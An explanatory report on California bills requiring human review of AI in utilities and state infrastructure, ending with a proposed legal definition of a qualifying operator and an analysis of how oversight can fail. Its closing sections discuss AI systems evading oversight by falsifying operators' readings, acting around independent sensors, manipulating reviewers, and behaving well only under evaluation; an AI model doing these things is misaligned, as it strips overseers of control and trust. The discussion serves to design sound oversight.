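Jerry McNerney, the California state senator behind the No Robo Bosses Act, wrote two bills that would have required people to review what AI systems do in critical infrastructure. SB 833 covered state agencies, and SB 1011 covered electricity and gas utilities. Neither became law, but legislators, unions and utilities argued over the wording for 18 months, and the successive drafts are the closest thing yet to a detailed example of such a rule.

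### SB 833 and the approval of every action

SB 833 began in February 2025 as a statement that the legislature intended to prohibit AI from making or executing plans on critical infrastructure, according to CalMatters' *SB 833*. By late March, McNerney had replaced the ban with a review requirement. A state agency in charge of critical infrastructure would have to monitor its AI systems in real time, and review and approve anything they proposed before it took effect. The Senate passed the bill 37–0 on 3 June 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB833* (2025).

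The "operator" in this bill was a state agency, not a person, which narrowed the bill's reach. It would have applied to systems such as the transport department's AI-controlled traffic signals and the fire service's wildfire-detection cameras. It did not cover the private companies, such as Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), that supply most of California's electricity and gas. The non-profit corporation that runs most of the high-voltage grid probably isn't a state agency either.

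The bill also required very little of the human who approved each action. Its last version, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 833* (2026), required each agency to designate at least one employee as "oversight personnel" and give that employee annual training in AI safety. This employee would set up and run the oversight mechanism, which had to ensure that "a human" approved each action. The bill did not require the approver to have any training, expertise or power to refuse, so an agency could have trained a manager and left the approvals to an untrained temporary worker.

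The Senate's version exempted an existing automated system from both monitoring and approval, but only if human oversight would cause an immediate pause that destabilised it. In July 2025 an Assembly committee substituted a looser test. If the agency's own oversight personnel decided that prior approval was "substantially disruptive to the operation of the covered AI system", the agency could review the system's actions periodically instead. Real-time monitoring would continue.

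The new exception covered both existing and future systems, and it depended on whether prior approval would disrupt the AI system, not the infrastructure. Prior approval almost always disrupts a fast AI system, because it makes the system wait. An agency whose software proposed 600 actions a shift could therefore have reviewed a monthly sample instead of approving each action, without any outside body's agreement. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 833 (McNerney)* (2025), the exception was meant to let each agency fit the oversight to its own circumstances.

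A footnote in the same analysis gives a reason this much trust might be misplaced. The state's technology department asked 204 state bodies whether they used high-risk automated decision systems, and all 198 that replied said no. The official definition mostly covered decisions on matters such as housing and jobs, so a wildfire camera might properly fall outside it. Even so, the committee found the result difficult to reconcile with how widely agencies were using AI.

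### Why SB 833 stalled

Technology and business groups opposed the bill in the Assembly over a duty to report AI accidents, which had been added in a version from early July. TechNet, an industry association, argued that the state might not keep companies' confidential data safe, and that firms that did not run the infrastructure could not know about an incident in time to report it. McNerney dropped the reporting duty, and the committee approved the bill 15–0. Dropping the duty also removed the bill's only penalty, because the fines had applied to late reports and never to a failure to review.

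California Assembly Appropriations Committee's *SB 833 (McNerney)* (2025) estimated that the bill might cost state agencies a combined tens of millions of dollars a year. The Office of Emergency Services expected to need six full-time staff and $4.6 million in the first year. The fire service reported that people already oversaw its AI tools, but it could not estimate what that oversight cost.

In August 2025 the committee put the bill on its suspense file, where it keeps expensive bills until it decides on them together. On 13 August 2026 it held the bill there, which ended its chances of becoming law. The bill's compliance date, 1 July 2026, had already passed. Appropriations committees seldom explain such decisions, but cost seems the most likely reason, because no group was still publicly attacking the idea of human approval.

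### SB 1011 and the automatic switch

By then McNerney had tried again with SB 1011, which he introduced in February after his first bill ran into trouble in the Assembly (DiFeliciantonio, 2026, *California lawmaker is trying again on AI in infrastructure*). The new bill covered private and public utilities, and its first draft was far stricter than SB 833.

Under that draft, a utility could use a high-risk automated system only if a human reviewed and approved its output. High-risk systems included software that issued or prioritised switching, load transfers and changes to gas flow. Only a licensed engineer could approve an output that amounted to an engineering decision. The software could not carry out actions by itself, and the utility had to test each system for 18 months, with people approving every change, before relying on it.

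In the imaginary control room, these rules would have required the operator to approve every switching proposal. They would also have applied to equipment that few people think of as AI, such as reclosers on power lines and the valves that close some gas pipelines automatically in an earthquake. A recloser is a switch that cuts the current when it senses a fault and restores it if the fault was temporary, such as a branch brushing the line. The California Senate Energy, Utilities and Communications Committee's *SB 1011* (2026) concluded that the draft covered both devices, and that requiring human approval of every output might stop utilities from using them. The California Municipal Utilities Association called the draft a "de-facto ban" on automated decision systems.

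The utilities were right about this. A recloser that has to wait for a person gives much less protection against fire, and requiring an engineer to approve closing a gas valve once an earthquake has started would make nobody safer. The draft also overlapped with existing rules and may have been weaker than them. It gave utilities 24 hours to report an incident involving an automated system, while the state's utilities regulator already asked for reports of serious incidents within two hours, or four outside working hours.

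McNerney accepted the committee's amendments at a hearing on 13 April, and the committee approved the bill 13–3. The amended bill dropped the wider category of automated decision systems and applied only to AI models. It left the detailed standards to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates private utilities and would have until 1 January 2028 to adopt them. Publicly owned utilities would have to adopt policies consistent with those standards.

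This partly solved the recloser problem, because the CPUC would decide on the "placement" of human review. It could have required people to approve a fast system before the utility installed it, and to approve slower decisions one at a time.

### Four conditions for a reviewer

The energy committee's published list of suggested amendments did not mention human review, but the text that McNerney took to the next committee a week later described the reviewer with some care. According to California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 1011 (McNerney)* (2026), the CPUC's standards would have had to ensure that the staff who reviewed an AI model's output:

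- had relevant expertise in the area of operations that the model affected
- had enough information, time and access to data to evaluate the output meaningfully
- could reject, change or postpone it without adverse consequences for themselves
- did not work under a workflow, performance target or operational pressure that made rejection impractical.

A separate clause required the utility to show that it would employ enough reviewers to keep review from being "rendered nominal by understaffing".

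The European test for meaningful human involvement already included expertise and the authority to refuse. The valuable additions were enough time and freedom from pressure, because the employer controls both. An operator with 48 seconds for a four-minute check does not have enough time, however well qualified they are. A batch-approval workflow like Cigna's makes careful disagreement impractical. The staffing clause put the burden of proof on the utility, as the Amsterdam court did with Uber, but it did so before anything had gone wrong.

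The clause also tied the number of jobs to the amount of review, so a utility could not satisfy it by employing one well-paid person to approve everything.

However, all four conditions concern the reviewer's circumstances. An expert with plenty of time and nothing to fear could still approve proposals without reading them, and the utility would have complied. The experiments on automation bias suggest that some reviewers would do that. The CPUC could have required utilities to test reviewers with planted errors, but the April text did not oblige it to. The text also did not specify how much time was "sufficient".

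### Twenty-six days later

The four conditions were added to the printed bill on 22 April and removed on 18 May. The later text, which GovBuddy's *SB 1011* (2026) reproduces with the deleted wording, also drops the phrase about understaffing. In its place, the bill required utilities to maintain staffing "sufficient to support meaningful human review and approval processes" and left the CPUC to decide what was sufficient. The CPUC would also set review requirements for any use of AI that was high-risk, safety-sensitive or likely to have a material operational impact. The bill did not define these terms, or "meaningful".

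The CPUC could have restored all four conditions when it wrote its standards, or it could have required much less. It would have had to consult the affected unions only about the utilities' compliance plans. Its enforcement powers would still have been strong, because breaking a CPUC rule is a crime under existing law, and the bill would have let the commission prohibit a utility from using a model altogether.

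The California Senate Appropriations Committee made the amendments partly because of cost. The committee's *SB 1011 (McNerney)* (2026) estimated that the April version would cost the CPUC about $1.4 million a year. After the amendments, the committee expected costs in the high hundreds of thousands of dollars. A difference of half a million dollars would be about four cents a year for each of the roughly 12 million electricity customers of the state's three largest private utilities.

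Neither estimate included the cost of the reviewers, which was the greater expense. A control room that now has one operator and needed five would have to fill four more positions around the clock, which would mean hiring about 17 people, and customers would eventually pay for them. The May version still required enough staff, but a regulator trying to keep bills down could have accepted fewer.

The committee's other reason was flexibility. That is a fair argument for letting the CPUC decide which AI systems need review, since utilities use AI for tasks as different as searching old documents and spotting wildfires. It is a weaker argument for dropping the conditions. Whatever the software does, someone who reviews an important output needs time and the freedom to reject it, and it is hard to think of a case where a regulator would want to waive either condition.

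On 28 May McNerney moved SB 1011 to the inactive file, so the full Senate did not vote on it. He does not seem to have explained why. LegiScan's *CA SB1011* (2026) lists no later action. Both bills lapsed when the two-year session ended on 30 November, so McNerney would have to start again in the session that opens on 7 December.

### The case for and against SB 1011

The bill was sponsored by unions, including the state labour federation and unions for utility workers and engineers. Joe Steinberg, a PG&E engineer who testified for one of them, gave the most concrete evidence. Over 130,000 customers lost power in the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, which also left Waymo's cars waiting for their remote assistants. PG&E gave customers far too optimistic estimates of when their power would return. Steinberg testified that PG&E attributed the errors to an AI tool trained only on smaller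 outages, according to the hearing transcript published by CalMatters.

The tool had no authority to operate switches, so the incident is limited evidence about reviewing control decisions. But it shows that an AI system can fail in the kind of emergency where people most need it. A reviewer would have helped only if they had known that an outage of that size was new to the tool, or had enough experience to find the estimates implausible. Steinberg also pointed out that three people check his own team's gas designs before construction starts, and he wanted AI output to get at least as much scrutiny.

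Ivan Fernandez of the labour federation told the committee that the sponsors wanted to protect workers' role, not to prevent the use of AI tools. McNerney's concessions on reclosers and on the regulator support this, but they did not win over the opponents. San Diego Gas and Electric and Southern California Gas, which had opposed the first draft unless it was amended, were still listed as opponents in May.

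California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 1011* (2026) sets out the remaining objections, including the California Chamber of Commerce's view that the definition of an AI model was still broad enough to cover decades-old systems for managing outages and controlling power plants. That definition was already in California law and covers only systems that "infer" how to produce an output. A recloser that follows a fixed rule arguably doesn't infer anything, but a power plant's control system might be harder to classify.

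Other opponents doubted that the CPUC was equipped to regulate AI. An association of public power agencies in Southern California objected that the bill would extend the CPUC's power over utilities that answer to local voters, and would require even utilities that don't use AI to write an AI policy. An exemption for those without AI would easily have fixed the second problem. The state's licensing board for engineers also opposed the bill, which is a little surprising given its own demanding test of responsible charge. The floor analysis lists the board as an opponent but doesn't give its reasons.

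### What the April text left out

Neither bill specified where the reviewer had to be. A utility could have met all four April conditions with qualified engineers in Manila who had ample time to review each proposal. SB 1011 did say that AI must not displace employees needed for safe service, and a union might have cited that clause against a plan to move the jobs abroad. But the clause covered only workers displaced by software, not those replaced by workers in another country.

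The April text would have handled workload better. It did not limit the number of sites per operator, but a person with thirty alarms to answer at once does not have sufficient time for all of them, and the utility's staffing plan would have had to account for that.

Neither bill mentions AI-directed workers. The April version would probably have required someone to approve the software's decision before the technician in arrangement D opened the switch, but that person could have been the technician. If the utility named the technician as the reviewer, the condition on information would have required it to supply data on the wider network. If it named someone else, the bill would not have protected the technician from adverse consequences for refusing, because that protection covered only reviewers.

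### Rules that are in force

Montana's law on AI in critical infrastructure is much weaker. The Right to Compute Act, which Governor Greg Gianforte signed in April 2025, mainly limits the state's power to restrict the private use of computers. Where an AI system wholly or partly controls a critical infrastructure facility, the Act also requires the organisation that deploys the system to develop a reasonable risk management policy after deployment. The policy must take account of a recognised framework, such as the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. An earlier draft would have required a way to disable the AI and return the facility to human control, but the final text does not.

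A Montana utility could therefore comply with this act by writing a policy, even if it ran arrangement E, with nobody in the control room. Federal grid standards would still require certified operators. No American state appears to have passed a law in 2026 that requires a person to approve an AI system's actions in infrastructure control.

California enacted McNerney's No Robo Bosses Act, which requires human review when software recommends dismissing a technician, but the state has no matching requirement for software-generated instructions to a technician to cut off service to a town.

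The nearest thing to the four conditions in existing law is a 2009 federal rule on pipelines, which was not written with AI in mind. It defines a controller as a qualified individual who monitors and controls a pipeline remotely from a control room and has "operational authority and accountability" for doing so. Companies must limit controllers' hours. At least once a year, they must also check that the amount of activity they direct to each controller leaves enough time to analyse alarms and react to them. If a gas company's software sent a controller 600 proposals a shift, the company would arguably have to count them, but the rule leaves it to the company to determine how many are too many.

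## Could one legal definition exclude all three kinds of nominal compliance?

Each of the laws and bills described so far has different gaps, so a legislature could try to combine the parts that work.

The definition below attempts this for a facility like the regional grid in the control-room example. It is this reference's own synthesis, and no legislature or scholar appears to have proposed it as a whole. A qualifying human operator would be a natural person who:

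1. has passed an examination on this particular facility
2. has the information, time and authority to refuse any action that needs approval
3. can check the state of the plant through at least one source that the AI system does not control
4. works on site, or where the same courts and inspectors can reach them
5. is responsible for no more than a set number of sites at once.

The facility would also have to meet two conditions:

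6. nobody and nothing except a qualifying operator directs the controls, apart from protective actions that such an operator has authorised in advance
7. if the operator withdraws, the plant moves to a safe state that does not rely on the AI system.

Most of the clauses adapt existing provisions. The examination comes from nuclear licensing, the power to refuse from the April text of SB 1011, and the location rule from the BUILD America 250 Act. The ban on direction by software extends California's AB 1979, which covers only health care. The nearest model for the maximum ratio is the older nuclear rule that sets a minimum number of operators for each plant.

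### When does a person's involvement amount to control?

Testing the definition requires an account of control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, developed one for autonomous weapons and hoped to extend it to self-driving cars. They argued that being "in the loop" is not enough, because a person can be present and able to affect part of a process, yet have no influence over the parts that matter more, or too little information to use their influence well.

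They proposed two conditions. The first, tracking, requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts, so that a change in either would change its behaviour. They give the example of software that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was detecting the snow in most of the wolf photographs, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. The second, tracing, requires that an outcome can be traced back to at least one person involved in the system's design or operation.

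A system can satisfy the tracking condition by responding to the reasons of its designers or of legislators, rather than those of an operator. An unstaffed substation whose software opened breakers exactly when its engineers would want might therefore be under meaningful human control. On this view, a legislature could remove any clause that assumes control must be exercised from the control room. That is reasonable if the purpose is safety or accountability. But the argument from dependence requires someone who can withhold cooperation now, which an engineer cannot do merely by having made sensible choices three years ago.

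Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, looked at the individual overseer. They argued that oversight is effective if the overseer has four things:

- causal power, meaning that they can make a real difference to the system or its effects
- epistemic access, meaning that they know enough about the situation and their options
- self-control, meaning that they can decide and follow through, which includes being awake and attentive
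- fitting intentions, meaning that they want to reduce the risk.

The first three are also what makes someone morally responsible for the result, so an operator who lacks one of them is the wrong person to blame for an accident.

The seven clauses cover causal power, knowledge and self-control reasonably well, but none covers intentions. Sterz and colleagues also found little about intentions in the AI Act. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that the framework lacks empirical validation, so it works better as a checklist than as proof that an operator will catch faults.

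### Qualification and refusal

The qualification clause excludes the untrained temporary worker whom SB 833 would have accepted as an approver. It also makes operators harder to replace when they refuse, as in nuclear licensing. Sterz and colleagues leave competence out of their definition because it only makes a person more likely to have the knowledge and self-control that matter, so they might remove this clause as redundant. A law has more reason to keep it, because an inspector can look up an examination result but not what someone understands.

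A utility could comply in name by teaching to the test, which the regulator could address by writing the examination itself and including software faults. A utility could also certify dozens of spare operators who never work a shift, which the regulator could address by letting certificates lapse when operators don't work regular shifts. Both measures cost money. The clause would also stop a small utility from getting help from its neighbours when several operators are ill.

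The refusal clause targets rubber-stamp approval. Sterz and colleagues call choices that make no real difference "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or an objection that the organisation always ignores. In an experiment on overseeing drones, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to a crash than those with a meaningful choice. People who cannot change an outcome may stop trying to understand it, though feeling less knowledgeable does not necessarily mean checking less carefully.

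Employers can discourage refusal without forbidding it. Operators who must file a report whenever they override the system may let a bad proposal through to avoid explaining themselves. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes similar pressure on American doctors, who must consult a risk-scoring algorithm before prescribing opioids. The company behind the algorithm insists that the score does not replace a doctor's diagnosis, but a doctor who overrules it risks prosecution for overprescribing.

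A utility could also replace approval with a veto. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* treats the two as different in kind. An action that needs approval waits until the person acts, but one subject to a veto goes ahead unless the person objects in time, and an operator with thirty alarms to answer would let most proposals through. The law should therefore require prior approval for irreversible actions that are slow enough to review. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that if an AI agent asks only after it has done something irreversible, the person has been notified but has not exercised control.

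The cost of this clause is mostly staff time, which is a strong reason to limit the approval requirement to high-risk actions.

### Readings that bypass the AI system

The operators at Three Mile Island had a misleading valve indicator and, as Crootof and colleagues point out, no instrument to show whether water covered the reactor core. An operator with good judgment, full authority and plenty of time could still have made the wrong decision. The independent-information clause is meant to keep an AI system from putting operators in the same position, whether by mistake or deliberately.

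The idea has some official support. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is guidance from security agencies in the United States, Australia and five other countries on using AI with equipment that controls physical processes. It suggests "alternative sensor output" as one way to give people a point at which to intervene where AI is changing how such equipment works. It also favors designs that send data out to the AI system without giving it standing access to the control network. An AI system that can only receive data has fewer opportunities to falsify the readings operators see.

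A utility would not have to duplicate every sensor. A cheap meter plugged into a wall socket can measure the grid's frequency, which falls when demand exceeds supply. The meter would not show which line is overloaded, so the utility would need separate sensors and a separate connection for its most important lines.

A firm could comply in name by installing a second screen fed by the same gateway as the first. An inspector could discover that by tracing the wiring, but would find it harder to discover that nobody looked at a genuine second screen. One remedy is to make operators record their own view before they see the AI system's proposal. Sterz and colleagues cite evidence that making people think about a case first partly counters their tendency to follow the machine's answer, although people accept such systems less readily. Recording a view first would also lengthen every review, so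 a regulator might require it only for a sample of proposals.

### Distance and workload

A utility with thirty sites could comply with the location clause by keeping one operator at each site around the clock, which takes 126 employees on 40-hour weeks, or by keeping one in a domestic control centre, which takes 4.2. Nearly every utility would choose the cheaper control centre, so the clause would exclude an operator in Manila but would seldom put anyone beside the equipment.

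This is enough if the aim is to let courts and inspectors reach the operator, but it is too weak to meet the argument from dependence, because staff in a domestic control centre still see only what the system transmits. A legislature concerned about dependence could allow a control centre only if people who can run the equipment by hand can reach each site within a set time, perhaps an hour. Under either version of the location clause, a utility could still comply in name by employing a domestic operator who repeated decisions made abroad, so the direction clause has to prevent that.

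The ratio clause is also expensive. In the earlier storm example, the utility needed ten operators to start work on the last of thirty alarms within six minutes. To meet that requirement, it would have to employ 42 people, or 1.4 per site, compared with 0.14 per site if one operator covers all the sites.

To save money, the utility might let the AI system handle more by itself whenever the operators were busy. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) warns that a similar arrangement could train operators to rubber-stamp, since people become more complacent when they have several tasks at once. It suggests recording everything the system handled without asking and regularly making people review a sample. An infrastructure law could go further and forbid the AI system from making more decisions by itself during an emergency than on a normal day.

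Other ways to evade the clause include counting thirty substations as one site and listing operators as available when they are asleep at home. The regulator itself would have to define what counts as a site and test the staffing with simulated alarms.

A ratio can also be too low. Sterz and colleagues warn that overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles could be so uneventful that a normal person's mind would wander. According to Crootof and colleagues, US railway rules address this problem by requiring the makers of automatic train-control systems to keep the operator involved for at least thirty minutes at a time. A utility that met a strict ratio by giving each operator one quiet site might need to do something similar.

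### Direction and withdrawal

The direction clause deals with the technician who opens whichever switch the software selects by requiring that somebody qualified has decided the switch should open. It also covers a foreign "adviser" whose answers determine what the system does, and a domestic operator who only passes those answers on.

The definition needs an exception for actions that are too fast for people, such as a recloser's. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* describes a car that brakes automatically in an emergency. Nobody has time to intervene, but a person can set the sensitivity and trigger distance beforehand and revise them after seeing how the car behaves. A qualified operator could set limits for the grid's protective equipment in the same way.

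This exception is probably the easiest part of the definition to abuse. A utility could authorise the AI system in advance to "keep the region stable" and never ask anyone again. As *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* notes, a person who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the plan's details. The authorisation should therefore name the equipment, the action and the conditions, and it should expire unless a qualified operator renews it. The main drawback is lost efficiency, because an AI system that could safely reroute power every few seconds would have to stay within limits that people have had time to understand.

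The safe-state clause gives a refusal practical consequences. If the plant carries on under AI control after its operators walk out, they have objected without withholding anything the system needs. For a grid, the safe state should end the AI system's authority over the equipment while keeping the electricity flowing. It cannot be a general shutdown, because a blackout would endanger people and any unhappy operator could cause one.

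*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* recommends mechanisms that return AI-run processes to traditional automation or manual operation, for example when the AI system's performance falls below a threshold. Triggering the same mechanisms when the people withdraw is this report's extension of the guidance.

A utility could comply in name by keeping an old control system that no longer worked or that nobody knew how to use. To prevent this, the regulator would have to make the utility run its network without AI for a day or so each year, preferably in mild weather. Maintaining two systems and rehearsing the switch between them may be the definition's largest lasting cost. The rehearsals would also preserve the kind of skills that let Ukrainian utility workers restore power in 2015.

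### The five arrangements again

The definition gives these results for the imaginary control room:

| Arrangement | Does it comply? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A. Operator on site studies each proposal and decides | Yes, if the operator has passed the local examination and has independent readings, and the grid can run without the AI system | Meets all seven clauses |
| B. Operator on site approves everything within seconds | No, if the operator lacks time to check; otherwise yes, on paper | Refusal |
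| C. Operator abroad watches thirty sites | No | Location and workload |
| D. Technician follows the software's instructions | No, unless a qualifying operator makes each decision | Direction |
| E. Nobody is there | No | No natural person |

The table treats the operator as one person. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) observes that several people or organisations may often need to share oversight. A team could share the work under this definition, but one named person should meet every clause for each high-risk action. Otherwise, a utility could comply by employing one person with the knowledge, another with the authority and a third in the right country.

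Like the four conditions in SB 1011, the clauses mostly describe the operator's circumstances, so they still do not exclude Arrangement B, in which the operator has time to check each proposal but approves everything unread.

### Proof before reliance

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 laws, proposals and other policy documents that call for people to oversee algorithms, and concluded that most research suggests people cannot reliably do what these policies ask. Part of the difficulty is that organisations tend to automate a task because a machine does it better than people, and then ask the same people to catch the machine's mistakes. The policies also create a false sense of security, because an agency can adopt a flawed algorithm and point to the human who oversees it.

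Green would put the burden of proof on the agency. Before adopting an algorithm, it would have to justify using one at all and show experimentally that people can oversee it. Developers would begin with quick experiments on lay people, then test the practitioners who would do the job. The agency would keep monitoring the results after adoption. It would also have to publish its justification and get approval from the public or a democratically accountable body. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar process for surveillance technology, which city departments may not use until the city council approves it.

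For the grid, this suggests an eighth clause, under which a utility could not count someone as a qualifying operator until it had shown that people in that job, with the same workload and software, catch planted faults. The clause would exclude the inattentive operator in arrangement B. As the experiment on hiring and lending showed, the test would also have to measure how many sound proposals the operators refuse. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends also looking at the reasons for rejections, the time spent and the reviewers' training.

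A short test would prove little. If an operator catches eight of ten planted faults, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true detection rate runs from about 44 to 97 per cent. With 80 out of 100, it narrows to between 71 and 87 per cent. Planting two faults in each shift of 600 proposals would keep them realistically rare, but planting 100 would take 50 shifts, or ten working weeks. If the supplier updates its AI model every month, the result would be out of date before the test ended. Pooling the results of ten operators would cut the time to one week, but the utility would learn less about each one. The utility would also need a separate safeguard to stop a planted fault from taking effect if an operator approved it.

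Expert review helped in some of the experiments described earlier, so Green's conclusion may be too pessimistic for trained operators. But the results varied widely between settings, which strengthens the case for testing each setting. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* similarly holds that nobody knows whether an approval step works until the organisation using it has tested it.

Green would leave a decision mostly or entirely to the algorithm if the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, because too much human involvement can make the result worse. Routine balancing of supply and demand might qualify. However, Green's standard for trustworthiness relies largely on evaluating the algorithm's accuracy and fairness, so an AI system that behaved well during evaluation but intended to act differently later might pass.

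### Regulating more than the operator

Crootof and colleagues think lawmakers often fall into the "MABA-MABA trap", named after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers notice a weakness in the machine, add a human with the matching strength, and assume the two will work well together. In practice, the human may slow the machine down while the machine's speed keeps the human from making an informed decision.

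"Humans in the Loop" first recommends stating what the person is for. It identifies nine possible roles, including correcting errors, taking responsibility, slowing a process down and, in the "warm body" role, preserving a job. An infrastructure law could name two purposes, catching dangerous errors and keeping the facility dependent on people's willing cooperation. If a utility later showed that software caught errors better than people did, it would have a good case for relaxing the approval requirement, but not for dropping the safe-state clause, which serves the second purpose.

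They would also object that five of the seven clauses are about the individual, although accidents often result from confusing displays, poor training or bad scheduling. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) likewise finds that failures are often outside the human's control, and warns against scapegoating that person. The utility should therefore be liable for breaches of the definition, and the law should give the software supplier duties too.

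Crootof and colleagues compare three American regulators that have written rules for whole systems of people and machines. The railway regulator is very prescriptive and even limits train-control displays to seven colours. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires a control room that reflects "state-of-the-art human factor principles", but leaves the details to 563 pages of guidelines. The medical device regulator gives more general advice, presumably because users and surroundings vary more. Crootof and colleagues think each approach might suit a different setting.

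### Three objections

One objection is that people make errors that automation avoids. Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, finds it puzzling that lawmakers want a human in the loop despite significant evidence that automation works well in fields such as health care and transport. Operators do harm whenever they refuse a sound proposal. Suppose one proposal in 1,000 is faulty, and an operator catches 70 per cent of faulty proposals but refuses 5 per cent of sound ones. The operator then blocks about 71 sound proposals for each faulty one. At these rates, review is worthwhile only if carrying out a faulty proposal does at least 71 times as much harm as refusing a sound one.

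That is unlikely for a small change in a power station's output, but quite likely for reconnecting a line while a crew is working on it. The objection is therefore a good reason to keep people out of routine and very fast decisions, but it is less convincing for rare, irreversible ones. It also relies on evidence about ordinary errors, which reveals little about an AI system that is trying to cause harm.

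Fixed staffing rules also become outdated. A limit of three sites per operator might be sensible now but wasteful in five years if better tools let one person handle ten. Performance-based rules avoid this by setting a result, such as starting work on every alarm within six minutes, and letting the utility decide how to achieve it. They may also be safer, because a utility can employ the required number of people and still respond too slowly.

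But performance rules require measurable outcomes, and the worst events are rare. A utility that has had no major blackout in ten years may have excellent operators or just good luck. Prescriptive rules are better for facts that an inspector can check directly, such as where the operator works and whether the second set of readings bypasses the AI system. Performance rules are better for workload and operators' ability to catch faults, which a regulator can test. The regulator could run new tests every few years and reset the maximum ratio based on the results. If it missed the deadline, the old limit would stay in force.

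The last objection is that a precise definition lets a company design a job that matches the wording and does nothing else. Sterz and colleagues keep words such as "sufficient" deliberately vague, since different systems need different amounts of oversight. Yet they also criticise Article 14 for being so vague that companies and courts may not know what it requires.

Tax law often deals with nominal compliance by adding a general rule against artificial arrangements to its detailed rules. An infrastructure law could provide that an arrangement does not comply if no qualifying operator actually makes the decisions about high-risk actions, even if the paperwork is in order. Utilities could fairly complain that they would not know in advance whether they complied. Approving their staffing plans beforehand would help, but a regulator under political pressure might approve weak plans. There is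 no direct evidence on how well such a rule would work for operator requirements.

### Deception, persuasion and dependence

An operator who satisfies every clause can still be wrong about the plant. The independent readings cover only some of the equipment, and an AI system that had information about which equipment they cover could take harmful actions that left those readings normal. The operator also relies on people whose work they cannot check. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss pilots, who have a duty to make sure their aircraft's systems will let them do the right thing but must still trust engineers, inspectors and mechanics. A grid operator would also have to trust the company that trained the AI system, and that company may not fully understand the system.

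An AI system can also be persuasive. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) reviews evidence that people mistake fluent writing and citations for signs of accuracy. They also prefer and trust systems that are more inclined to agree with them. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, correctly judged that a computer report of incoming American missiles was probably a false alarm. Unlike that warning system, a modern AI system could answer each of an operator's doubts.

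In the theory of responsibility that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use, a decision caused by psychological manipulation is not truly the person's own. A manipulated operator could therefore lose control of the plant without anyone breaching a clause. An inspector who read the conversation afterwards might not be able to tell manipulation from a good explanation.

No law can guarantee that operators want to prevent harm, either. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that more satisfying work could encourage good intentions, but says designers may not be able to stop people with conflicting interests or bad intentions from overseeing a system badly. Requiring two operators for the most dangerous actions would offer some protection if one were corrupt, but would help less if the same AI system had persuaded both.

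Gradual dependence may be a more common problem than deception. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* distinguishes people who form their own judgment alongside a machine from people who think by means of it, such as a surgeon who sees the structures under a patient's skin as a computer-generated overlay. A grid operator who learned the network from an AI system's displays could have genuine, independent readings and still interpret them using the AI system's account of the plant. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, experienced software developers already treat an AI agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do.

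Regular shifts without the AI system would probably slow this dependence. But as the software improved, those shifts would look more wasteful, and utilities would have a stronger case for asking the regulator to end them.
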